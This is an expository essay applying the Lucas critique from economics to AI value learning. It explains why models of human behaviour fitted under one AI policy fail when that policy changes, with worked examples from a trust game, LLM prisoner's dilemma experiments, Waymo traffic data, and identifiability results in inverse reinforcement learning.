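# The Lucas critique and learning human values from behaviour when the AI's own policy changes

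## Background: Lucas's argument and the inference of values from behaviour

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about when past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Robert Lucas made it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticising economists who used equations fitted to historical data to predict the effects of a new government policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so when government policy changes, their decisions change too, and the old equations no longer describe their behaviour.

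An AI system that tries to learn people's values from their behaviour faces a similar difficulty. People come to expect certain treatment from the system and adjust to it, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how they have adapted to the AI. If the AI then treats them differently, their behaviour may change even though their values have not.

The word "policy" has two meanings in this area. Economists use it for government policy, such as the taxes, regulations and interest rates set by ministries and central banks. Machine-learning researchers use it for a decision rule, so an AI's policy is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation.

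### Lucas's argument

The forecasting models of the time had a common form, which Lucas wrote as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$ (prices, output and so on), $x_t$ represents outside influences, including whatever the government controls, $\varepsilon_t$ represents random shocks, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two government policies, an economist puts the sequence of $x$ for each policy into the fitted equation and compares the predictions. The comparison is valid only if $\theta$ is the same under both policies.

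Lucas saw no reason to expect $\theta$ to stay constant when government policy changes. The equation summarises the decisions of households and firms, and their decisions about saving and investment depend on what they expect to happen. Those expectations therefore help determine $\theta$. Anyone who holds $\theta$ constant when policy changes is assuming that people will still expect the old policy after the new one takes effect.

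In the alternative that Lucas proposed, government policy is itself a rule with parameters $\lambda$, and the economy follows

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

A new policy changes both the values that $x$ takes and how people respond to any given value of $x$. The economist therefore has to estimate the function $\theta(\lambda)$, which is much harder than estimating one value of $\theta$.

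Lucas accepted that the models forecast well, but he thought the reason for their success had no bearing on the evaluation of new policies. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusted the intercept when recent errors all ran in the same direction. This keeps a model close to the data over the next few quarters, even while the true relationship drifts, but it doesn't show how that relationship would change under a different policy.

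### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve relating wage growth to unemployment in Britain from 1861 to 1913. Later forecasting models included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and simulations with them implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Economic theorists, most notably Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, disagreed.

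Lucas wrote down a small model in which the curve shows up in the data and the lasting trade-off does not exist. There are many sellers, and each sees only the price in its own market. That price (in logarithms) is the general price level $p$ plus a local disturbance. A seller wants to produce more when its own price is high relative to everyone else's, but cannot tell how much of a price rise is local and how much is general inflation. From past experience sellers expect a general price level $\bar p$, and the actual level varies around it with variance $\sigma^2$. The local disturbance averages zero and has variance $\tau^2$. Each seller makes the best guess it can from this information, and total output comes to

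$$y = y^* + b\,(p - \bar p), \qquad b = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $y^*$ is normal output and $\beta$ measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another. Output rises above normal only when prices are higher than people expected.

Now suppose that inflation has averaged $m$ per year, with random variation from year to year. People expect last year's price level plus $m$, and the equation becomes

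$$y_t = y^*_t + b\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) - b\,m.$$

An economist who plots output against inflation will find a steady upward line with slope $b$. Suppose $b$ is one half and $m$, the inflation people expect, is 2 per cent. In years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal. If a government kept inflation at 4 per cent to get that extra output every year, the gain would disappear once people understood the new policy, because $m$ would then be 4 per cent as well.

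The slope $b$ can change too, because it depends on $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ start out equal and government policy becomes erratic enough to triple $\sigma^2$, then $b$ falls by half. A more elaborate equation does not solve the problem. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of each year's inflation carries over to the next. An economist can then improve the fit by adding last year's inflation to the equation. The sum of the two inflation coefficients, the usual measure of a long-run trade-off, is $b(1-\rho)$, which is positive even though there is no long-run trade-off.

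### Regimes and deep parameters

A *regime* is the policy in force while someone observes people's behaviour, together with those people's understanding of the policy. A *deep parameter*, which economists also call policy-invariant, is a quantity that stays the same when the policy changes. In the Phillips curve example, $\beta$ is plausibly a deep parameter, since it reflects how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later. The slope $b$ and the intercept $-bm$ depend on the regime.

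A *reduced-form model*, such as the fitted Phillips curve, summarises observed behaviour without including the preferences and beliefs that produced it. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) notes that the coefficients of such models depend directly on people's decision rules and indirectly on the policies in force during the period the data cover. A *structural model*, such as Lucas's model of sellers, derives behaviour from preferences, beliefs and constraints, which the modeller estimates.

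A model can be called structural and still have parameters that change with policy. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, a survey of attempts to measure these quantities, Vansteenberghe (2026) stresses that data from a single regime cannot establish that parameters are invariant. He cites a 1976 result by Thomas Sargent, who showed that two reduced-form models can fit the same data equally well and differ only in which one still holds when the policy rule changes, so more data from the old regime would not distinguish them.

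The idea was older than Lucas's paper. Ragnar Frisch put it forward in 1938, Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944 and Jacob Marschak in 1953, and Lucas acknowledged Marschak and Jan Tinbergen as predecessors.

The critique's practical importance is less settled. In the studies that Vansteenberghe reviews, Glenn Rudebusch (2005) found it to be modest for models of monetary policy, but Jesper Lindé (2001) had argued that the standard statistical test cannot detect the problem in samples of realistic size. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) found that some models with forward-looking agents, which economists had built in response to Lucas, were less stable across changes of government policy than older backward-looking ones. By contrast, Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro (2020) attribute the flattening of the measured Phillips curve to central banks' success in stabilising inflation,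 which would be an example of the effect Lucas described. These mixed results give reason to doubt that any particular structural model has found the deep parameters. They are weaker evidence that fitted relationships are safe to rely on when policy changes, given Lindé's doubts about the test.

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas stretched a valid point into the claim that nobody can identify how government policy works when the government is also reacting to the economy. They point out that control engineers already had tools for systems with that kind of feedback. This is a fair complaint about the pessimism that followed Lucas's paper, but it concerns whether economists can estimate the quantities that stay the same when policy changes, and doesn't challenge his point that other quantities change with policy.

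How much the critique matters depends partly on the size of the policy change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that its predictions are open to Lucas's objection, but repeats a defence from earlier work by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest intervention. Lucas was less comfortable with this defence, because some policy changes alter behaviour at once and others still alter it, but slowly.

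The other condition is that people know the new rule. When a government makes a string of unannounced decisions, people learn the pattern gradually and in ways an outsider cannot predict, but there is some hope of forecasting their response to an announced rule that they understand. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

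### Learning values from behaviour

Value learning aims to have an AI system learn what people value instead of having a programmer write it down. In the version that *What is ambitious value learning?* describes, the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The approach is attractive because small errors in a hand-written objective can lead to bad results, and because machine learning is good at picking out one hypothesis from a vast number given suitable data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) places such methods within a wider family of approaches, most of which rest on assumptions such as the view that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.

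The main technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the computer finds behaviour that earns a high total score. This works for chess, where the reward is obvious, but it is much less clear what reward function to write for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

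To do this one needs a model of how a person chooses. Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ an action and $r(s,a)$ the reward. The person believes that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and gives the next period a weight $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The total value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of being in situation $s'$ and choosing well from there on. People do not always do the same thing in the same situation, so a common assumption is that they choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. Better actions are more likely, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the choice more consistent. The learner searches for the $r$ under which the recorded choices are most probable.

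The method works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application to Google Maps that used 110 million trips to estimate a 360-million-parameter model of drivers' route preferences. Routes recommended using the model were 16 to 24 per cent better by the developers' measure of overall route quality.

*Imitation learning* trains a model on pairs of situations and actions to reproduce the action a person would take in each situation, without using a reward function. It does not require assuming that the person chose well or had any reason for the choice.

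### The correspondence between the two fields

Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics in which economists estimate preferences from sequences of decisions. The two developed separately but arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the choice probabilities just given. A person's decision rule, the probability of each action in each situation, is the reduced form. The reward function $r$, the beliefs $p$ and the discount factor $\delta$ are the structure, which generates that rule. Structural estimation means trying to infer the structure from the rule.

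Imitation learning is therefore to inverse reinforcement learning what reduced-form econometrics is to structural econometrics. Lucas's argument applies to both pairs, and Rawat and Rust cite him for the view that structural models are better suited to predicting behaviour under untried policies. An imitator learns a decision rule and keeps following it after the conditions that made it sensible no longer hold, whereas a learner that has recovered the right preferences can work out what the person would do under the new conditions.

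Different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce identical behaviour, and a learner that settles on the wrong combination may predict no better than an imitator. Economists mostly want to use the estimates to predict responses to a changed government policy, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a system that performs as well as the expert it learns from. Researchers with the second aim can make a lot of progress without asking whether a reward function would still be accurate under other conditions.

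### When the observer is part of the environment

In the usual account of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner only watches the world in which the person acts. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns from city traffic and then fails on country roads, where traffic behaves differently. The car did not cause that difference, but when an AI assists, advises or allocates things to the people it learns from, its own policy is part of what they respond to. In the formula for $Q(s,a)$, the term $p(s'|s,a)$ includes what the person expects the AI to do next, so a new AI policy changes $p$ once people have understood it.

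For example, suppose an AI system allocates hours on a shared machine and grants half of whatever anyone requests. A researcher who needs 10 hours learns to ask for 20. An AI that imitates or extrapolates from her requests will predict that she will ask for 20, and one that reads requests as plain statements of need will conclude that she needs 20. If the designers then change the system to grant requests in full, she will receive twice what she needs until she notices the change and asks for 10. Her request is $w/g$, where $w$ is the number of hours she needs and $g$ is the fraction she expects the AI to grant. The need $w$ is the deep parameter. The formula is her *response function*, which maps the policy she expects from the AI to her behaviour, and it corresponds to Lucas's $\theta(\lambda)$.

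A central bank also estimates the behaviour of people who are watching it. But the economist who fits the equation and the official who sets the interest rate are usually different people, and the rules change rarely enough to debate each change separately. A single AI system can do both jobs, and it may revise its policy each time it learns something. Existing software that works this way often doesn't account for its influence on the people it learns from. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a recommendation algorithm that estimates users' tastes as if they were fixed, although its recommendations change them. This case is worse than Lucas's because the preferences themselves change, whereas his argument only requires expectations to change.

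No one in AI alignment seems to have cited Lucas when making this argument about an AI's own policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) come closest in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, a mathematical paper. They quote Lucas to explain why finding some reward function that reproduces people's behaviour is not enough to predict what they will do in a changed environment, but they do not consider the case where the change is in the learner. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) also invokes the critique, but about simulated people. It claims that language models standing in for human subjects are less exposed to Lucas's objection than older simulations, because they can reason about a new environment instead of following fixed rules.

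The argument for value learning therefore has to be assembled from separate literatures. Lucas and his predecessors argued that the patterns fitted to people's behaviour change with the policy those people face. Ng and Russell and those who followed them developed the mathematics of inferring rewards from choices, and Rawat and Rust matched it to the economists' distinction between structure and reduced form. The remaining part comes from research on strategic users, who act partly to influence what an algorithm learns about them and does later.

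## Why a model of behaviour fails when the AI's policy changes

A model fitted to people's behaviour under one AI policy can fail under another, because people adjust to the treatment they expect from the AI. The severity of the failure depends on how much the new policy changes their expectations and how much those expectations affect their choices.

### The argument step by step

In the formula for $Q(s,a)$, the belief $p(s'|s,a)$ about what will happen next has two ingredients when an AI is involved. Write $b$ for the AI's action and $\pi^e(b|s,a)$ for the probability that the person expects the AI to take $b$ after she takes $a$ in situation $s$. Write $T(s'|s,a,b)$ for the probability that the two actions together lead to $s'$. Then

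$$p(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \pi^e(b|s,a)\,T(s'|s,a,b).$$

$T$ describes how the world works, and a new AI policy leaves it alone. The expected policy $\pi^e$ changes as soon as people understand that the AI now behaves differently. Since $p$ enters $Q$, and $Q$ fixes the probability of each choice, what people do depends on their reward function $r$ and on $\pi^e$ together:

$$\text{behaviour} = B(r, \pi^e).$$

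With $r$ held constant, $B$ is the response function.

Suppose an AI has followed policy $\pi_0$ for long enough that people expect it. An imitator, or any other reduced-form model, trained in that period can at best learn $B(r,\pi_0)$, which is one point on the response function. The designers then introduce $\pi_1$ and people come to expect that instead. The model still predicts $B(r,\pi_0)$, so it is wrong by

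$$B(r,\pi_1) - B(r,\pi_0).$$

As with the Phillips curve, neither more data from the old period nor a more elaborate model reduces this error. The usual test on held-out data would not reveal it, because that data also comes from the period of $\pi_0$.

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. When a change in the learner's own policy causes the shift, the model becomes unreliable just when someone uses it to choose a better policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns against expecting modelling change over time to solve the problem, because the models Lucas criticised already did that.

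Economists face the same gap in their data when a government has only ever tried one policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, whose tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Danish sales records therefore contain very little about what people would buy under a lower tax. To address this, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated the market at other tax rates. An AI that has followed a single policy since its release, like someone with only the sales records, has very little data on how people would behave under a different policy.

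### A trust game

A small game shows how large the error can be. A person may decline to deal with an AI, in which case each side gets 30 points, or she may trust it. If she trusts it, the AI reciprocates with probability $q$ and she gets 70 points; otherwise it keeps everything and she gets nothing. Trusting is worth $70q$ points to her on average, which beats the certain 30 whenever $q$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose she chooses by the noisy rule introduced earlier, with $\alpha = 8$. The probability that she trusts the AI is then

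$$P(\text{trust}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(70q-30)/8\big)}.$$

When $q$ rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the value of trusting the AI rises from 17.5 to 63 points, and she goes from trusting it about 17 per cent of the time to about 98 per cent. Her preferences are the same in both cases, since all she wants is more points. She behaves differently because the AI is more reliable and she knows it.

A model that has learned only how often people trust the AI at $q = 0.25$ will predict 17 per cent at $q = 0.9$ as well. Suppose the designers use it to decide whether to make the AI more reliable. At $q = 0.25$ people average 27.8 points per encounter. If 17 per cent of them still trusted the AI at $q = 0.9$, the average would rise to 35.7, a gain of about 8. But nearly everyone would trust it, and the average would be 62.5, a gain of almost 35. If the improvement required giving up 10 points per encounter,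 designers relying on the model would reject it, even though it would leave people almost 25 points better off per encounter.

The model can also overestimate trust. Fitted at $q = 0.9$, it predicts 98 per cent trust under any policy, so designers who relied on it might conclude that the AI could keep everything every time and still be trusted. Once people understood the new policy, they would trust the AI only about 2 per cent of the time. A government makes the same mistake when it tries to raise output permanently through inflation.

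A learner trying to infer values can also wrongly attribute the 17 per cent to a dislike of dealing with machines. Nothing in the data from $q = 0.25$ would contradict that explanation.

### Experiments with selfish, cooperative and fair agents

The figures above follow from an assumed choice rule. The closest experimental evidence that people respond to an AI's policy comes from Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other got 10. The experimenters exchanged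 the points for money.

Each student played ten rounds with a new partner every time, and the partners sent each other two messages before choosing. Some students played with other students, and the rest played with agents running on the language model GPT-4 with one of three personas: selfish, cooperative or fair. The selfish agents were instructed to care only about their own payoff, the cooperative agents to maximise both players' payoffs, and the fair agents to value fairness and the other player's payoff but give somewhat more weight to their own. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, the fair ones usually did and the selfish ones mostly defected. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines, and the other half knew only that they might be either. This made eight groups of 144.

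The table shows the differences in how often students cooperated, relative to the groups with human partners. These differences are in the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

| Partner | Students who knew what their partner was | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | 4 points lower (not significant) | 2 points lower (not significant) |
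| Cooperative agent | 17 points lower | 6 points lower (not significant) |
| Selfish agent | 27 points lower | 13 points lower |

Among students who knew what they were playing with, the gap is about half a standard deviation for cooperative agents and about one standard deviation for selfish agents. A model trained on students who faced fair agents would overstate cooperation with selfish agents by about 23 percentage points.

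Agents that always cooperated got less cooperation than fair agents, by 13 points. Someone who accepted that behaviour depends on the AI's policy, but assumed that people care only about their own points, would have predicted the opposite. Defecting gains a player 10 points against a partner who cooperates and 30 against one who defects, so if people choose with some noise, as in the trust game, they should cooperate most with a partner who always cooperates. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents resembled people, who are ready to cooperate with strangers but not unconditionally. They also asked the students to guess how often others in their group had cooperated. The guesses were high with fair agents but divided with cooperative agents, where some students thought others would return the kindness and some thought others would exploit it.

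The finding about always-cooperative agents needs some caution, because the comparison of fair with cooperative agents is also a comparison between two universities. According to the preprint, the students who knew they were facing fair agents were in Xi'an, while those who knew they were facing humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents were in Kunming. Among the students who did not know what their partners were, the difference between fair and cooperative agents was only 4 points, well within chance. The comparison of cooperative with selfish agents is more reliable because both groups were in Kunming. Students there cooperated about 10 points more with the cooperative agents.

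Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of what the agents chose, because the persona also shaped what they wrote. More than 99 per cent of the time, all three kinds of agent said they meant to cooperate, so the promise itself hardly varied. But the students rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer and more courteous than the fair agents', and rated the selfish agents' messages lower on both counts. Separating the two influences would require keeping the messages the same and varying only the probability that the agent cooperates. Each student also met only one persona, so the experiment compares different people under different policies and has no data on how the same people respond when the policy changes. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

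Messages can have a large effect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80 per cent chance after each round that the game would continue with the same partner. People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds without any conversation and in 84 per cent when there was one chat before the game. The AI's choices were much the same either way: it opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. The chat probably worked in part by changing what people expected the AI to do, which is why $B$ contains the expected policy and not the actual one. It also let people make promises of their own, and they almost always kept their promises to cooperate.

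The AI in that experiment was very cooperative, and among people who could chat before every round, those playing the AI cooperated at least as much as those playing a human. The result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because the games were repeated. GPT-5.2 retaliated when someone defected, and for longer than human players did. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a student who cheated one of GPT-4's cooperative personas never met that partner again. If so, even knowing how people respond to a policy in one setting would not be enough to predict how they respond to it in another.

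### Drivers and pedestrians around automated vehicles

Public roads provide evidence on a larger scale and with real consequences. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings made by the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. They measured the gap between vehicles when a human driver changed lanes and cut in ahead of another vehicle. The vehicle behind was the Waymo car in 706 cases and another human-driven vehicle nearby in 3,172. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Traffic was faster where drivers cut in on the Waymo car, but the gaps were still 7.51 and 9.25 metres when the comparison used only vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

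Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car that they know will give way. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will stop. Others may have noticed that these cars brake smoothly and reliably, and adjusted their sense of what is safe. In both cases the driver still wants to get ahead without crashing, but expects the vehicle behind to behave differently. Only 9 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo left less than 5 metres, compared with 14 per cent ahead of human drivers, which fits the second explanation, or the effect of the car's own braking, better than the first.

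The difference is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and expectations may not explain all of it. Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle in front, which changes the gaps available to other drivers. The measurements may also be inexact. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) used the same recordings in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* and declined to draw conclusions about real traffic because of inaccuracies in the data. But a field test with 18 drivers, which both papers cite, also found that people accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles.

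If the effect is real, it matters to anyone who plans or simulates traffic, because standard simulators take their gap sizes from studies of human drivers only. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles allow at least 2 metres of extra room when a car in the next lane might cut in. That is a sensible response to drivers' current behaviour, but it also changes the vehicles' policy. Drivers who learned that the vehicles now gave way even earlier might cut in closer still, and 2 metres would no longer be the right figure.

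Waymo has changed how its cars drive since the recordings, which come from a dataset first described in 2021. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian was nearly across. Waymo explained in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". A driver who has learned that Waymos always give way will have to relearn how they behave, and the median of 7.58 metres may already be out of date.

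Another result from traffic research shows that inverse reinforcement learning is open to the same problem. Chung and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues (2022), who inferred reward functions for drivers following other vehicles. The inferred rewards differed depending on whether the vehicle in front was automated or human-driven, which Chung and colleagues report as a difference in the drivers' preferences. It seems at least as likely that the drivers wanted the same combination of speed and safety in both cases but expected the automated vehicle to brake differently. If so, the inferred reward function partly encoded the other vehicle's policy and would change if that policy did.

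Studies disagree about how pedestrians respond to automated vehicles. Among the studies that *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews, one from France found that people in a virtual-reality street hesitated before crossing in front of automated vehicles, but 493 Australians surveyed by questionnaire were more willing to cross in front of them than in front of human drivers. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians gave way more often to automated vehicles in dangerous encounters, although the encounters came from a learned simulation. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites one study in which people took more risks because they expected the vehicles to yield, and an observational study on real streets that found no difference.

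These results are compatible with the argument. Pedestrians have reason to step out if they think an automated vehicle is certain to stop, and to wait if they are unsure what it will do. So to correct a model of pedestrians for the presence of automated vehicles, we need to know what those pedestrians believe about the vehicles.

### When the fitted model survives

The error $B(r,\pi_1) - B(r,\pi_0)$ is sometimes zero or too small to matter, and then a model that only summarises past behaviour is good enough.

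People may not notice that the policy has changed, and as long as they still expect $\pi_0$, they behave as they did under $\pi_0$. Chung and colleagues mention field experiments in which drivers treated automated vehicles differently only when they could see that they were automated. In the trust game, it is harder to notice that the AI has become more reliable than that it has become less reliable. A person who declines never finds out what the AI would have done, and at $q = 0.25$ she trusts it only about once in six encounters, so she sees little evidence of an improvement. Starting from $q = 0.9$, she trusts it nearly every time and would soon discover that it had become worse.

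This protection tends not to last. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) distinguishes between unusual decisions that people see as disturbances within a stable regime and those they see as signs that the rule has changed. A few odd decisions can pass for disturbances. But if they all deviate in the same direction, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* points out, people who look ahead will notice the pattern and revise their beliefs about future policy. Expectations can also change when the policy has not. A news report about an AI's unreliability could change how people treat it overnight, and the fitted model would then fail.

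In other cases people notice the change but it gives them no reason to act differently. Under the choice rule used here, choices depend only on the differences in value between the options. If the AI in the trust game began to give everyone 10 extra points whether or not they trusted it, both options would improve equally and people would trust it as often as before. They would be better off, but their behaviour would not show it. Behaviour would also stay the same if the AI changed something people don't care about, which may include what it does with the points it keeps.

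Finally, the new policy may differ too little from the old one to matter. Some economists build an estimation strategy on such small changes. Whether a change is small enough depends on how much people already trust the AI. If $q$ rises from 0.9 to 1, trust goes from 98 to 99 per cent, and a model fitted at 0.9 remains nearly right. If $q$ rises by the same amount from 0.4 to 0.5, trust goes from 44 to 65 per cent, because people who were close to undecided now have a reason to accept. The designers cannot tell which of these two situations they are in from behaviour recorded under a single policy alone.

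## What it takes to recover preferences that survive a change of policy

To predict how people will respond to a policy they have never faced, a learner needs to know their reward function $r$, which stays the same when the AI's policy changes. But behaviour under one policy usually fits many reward functions, which predict different behaviour under another policy. Observing people under several policies rules out some of these reward functions, provided the policies differ enough and the learner can assume something about how people plan.

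The results below suppose that the learner already knows what people believe about the AI. Economists usually justify this by assuming *rational expectations*: people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is especially strong just after an AI's policy changes.

### What choices reveal

Economists and machine-learning researchers both describe the person's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $r(s,a)$, probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and discount factor $\delta$ already introduced. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The AI's policy is part of $p$, so if people's beliefs are correct, a new AI policy gives them a new environment to plan in. Theorems about learning rewards from people in different environments therefore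 apply to people who face different AI policies.

The choice rule from the trust game, which makes the probability $P(a|s)$ of an action proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, is the *softmax* rule. Economists derive it by supposing that a person always takes the action she likes best, but that her liking for each action includes a random part that only she can see. Machine-learning researchers get the same formula by giving the decision maker a bonus for varying her actions. On either account, comparing two actions gives

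$$\log \frac{P(a|s)}{P(a'|s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')}{\alpha}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $a'$, which a learner can calculate from how often people choose each. From these choices alone, the learner can infer differences in long-run value $Q$, but not its level. It also can't tell how much of a difference comes from immediate reward and how much from what the person expects to gain later.

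With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which is $n$ too few. Cao and colleagues proved that the missing numbers are the values of the $n$ states. For any state values $V(s)$, exactly one reward function gives the states those values and produces the observed behaviour.

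### Two explanations of the same behaviour

*Potential-based shaping* is a way to get from one of these reward functions to another. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and let

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s'|s,a) - h(s).$$

At each step the person gains the expected discounted $h$ of the next state and loses the $h$ of the current one. These gains and losses cancel over time, except for the $h$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever she does. She therefore has no reason to act differently under $r_h$ than under $r$. But the cancellation depends on the probabilities $p$, so if they change while $r_h$ stays the same, the two reward functions can lead to different behaviour.

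Suppose the person in the trust game cares only about points. Her reward is then 70 if the AI reciprocates her trust, 0 if it doesn't and 30 if she declines to deal with it, and the act of choosing has no reward of its own. The outcome follows at once, so $\delta$ can be 1. Let $h$ be 70, 0 and 30 in the three outcome states and 30 at the start. At $q = 0.25$, the shaped reward is $0.25 \times 70 - 30 = -12.5$ for trusting and $30 - 30 = 0$ for declining, and the reward in every outcome state becomes 0. These shaped rewards describe a person who doesn't care how the game turns out but dislikes trusting the AI by the equivalent of 12.5 points.

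| Explanation | Trust at $q = 0.25$ | Trust at $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| She values the outcomes at 70, 0 and 30 | 17 per cent | 98 per cent |
| She dislikes trusting by 12.5 and does not care about the outcome | 17 per cent | 17 per cent |

Both explanations fit the data from $q = 0.25$ perfectly. The dislike explanation fails at $q = 0.9$ because its figure of $-12.5$ depends on the old value of $q$. If the learner redid the shaping with $q = 0.9$, it would get $+33$ and predict correctly, but to do so it would need to know that the outcomes are worth 70, 0 and 30.

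A perfect fit to someone's behaviour is weak evidence that a learner has found their preferences, because, as Rawat and Rust note, setting the reward of each action to $\alpha \log P(a|s)$ reproduces any behaviour exactly. This reward function is only a record of what people did, so it is no better than imitation at predicting what they would do under a new policy.

### Observing people under two policies

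Suppose the learner also sees how people behave at $q = 0.9$. The log-odds of trusting the AI are $-1.56$ at $q = 0.25$ and $4.13$ at $q = 0.9$. A fixed dislike of trusting would give the same log-odds at both values of $q$, so the difference rules out that explanation.

If only the outcomes matter to people, the two numbers also reveal what the outcomes are worth. Count getting nothing as zero, and let $u$ be the value of trust that the AI reciprocates and $d$ the value of declining. Then

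$$\frac{0.25\,u - d}{\alpha} = -1.56, \qquad \frac{0.9\,u - d}{\alpha} = 4.13.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $u/\alpha = 8.75$, so $d/\alpha = 3.75$. The ratio of $u$ to $d$ is therefore 70 to 30. The learner cannot find the scale of $u$ and $d$ without knowing $\alpha$, because doubling all three leaves every choice probability unchanged. It doesn't need the scale to predict trust at other values of $q$.

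Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Each environment leaves the learner with the true reward function plus any shaping term calculated from that environment's probabilities. A false reward function fits behaviour in both environments only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term that the two environments share. The question is therefore which functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ satisfy

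$$\delta \sum_{s'} h_1(s')\,p_1(s'|s,a) - h_1(s) = \delta \sum_{s'} h_2(s')\,p_2(s'|s,a) - h_2(s)$$

for every state and action. If this requires $h_1$ or $h_2$ to be constant, then people's behaviour in the two environments identifies the reward function up to an added constant, which has no effect on choices. The theorem takes $\alpha$ as known. It also covers people who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates.

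Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. They arrange the transition probabilities of the two environments in a single matrix with $2n$ columns, where $n$ is again the number of states. Behaviour identifies the reward function up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank $2n - 1$, meaning all but one of its columns are independent. They add that the data could come from a single person whose environment changes over time, as long as her reward function stays fixed and she adapts to the changes. Someone whose AI system gets a new policy is in this situation.

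An AI's policy will often fail this test, because it affects only some of the probabilities. In the trust game, changing $q$ changes only what happens after people trust the AI. Without the assumption that only outcomes matter, the data also fit a person who values the outcomes at 70, 0 and 20 and assigns a value of −10 to the act of trusting, since $70q - 10 - 20$ equals $70q - 30$. However much $q$ varied, the data would not distinguish her from someone who cares only about points.

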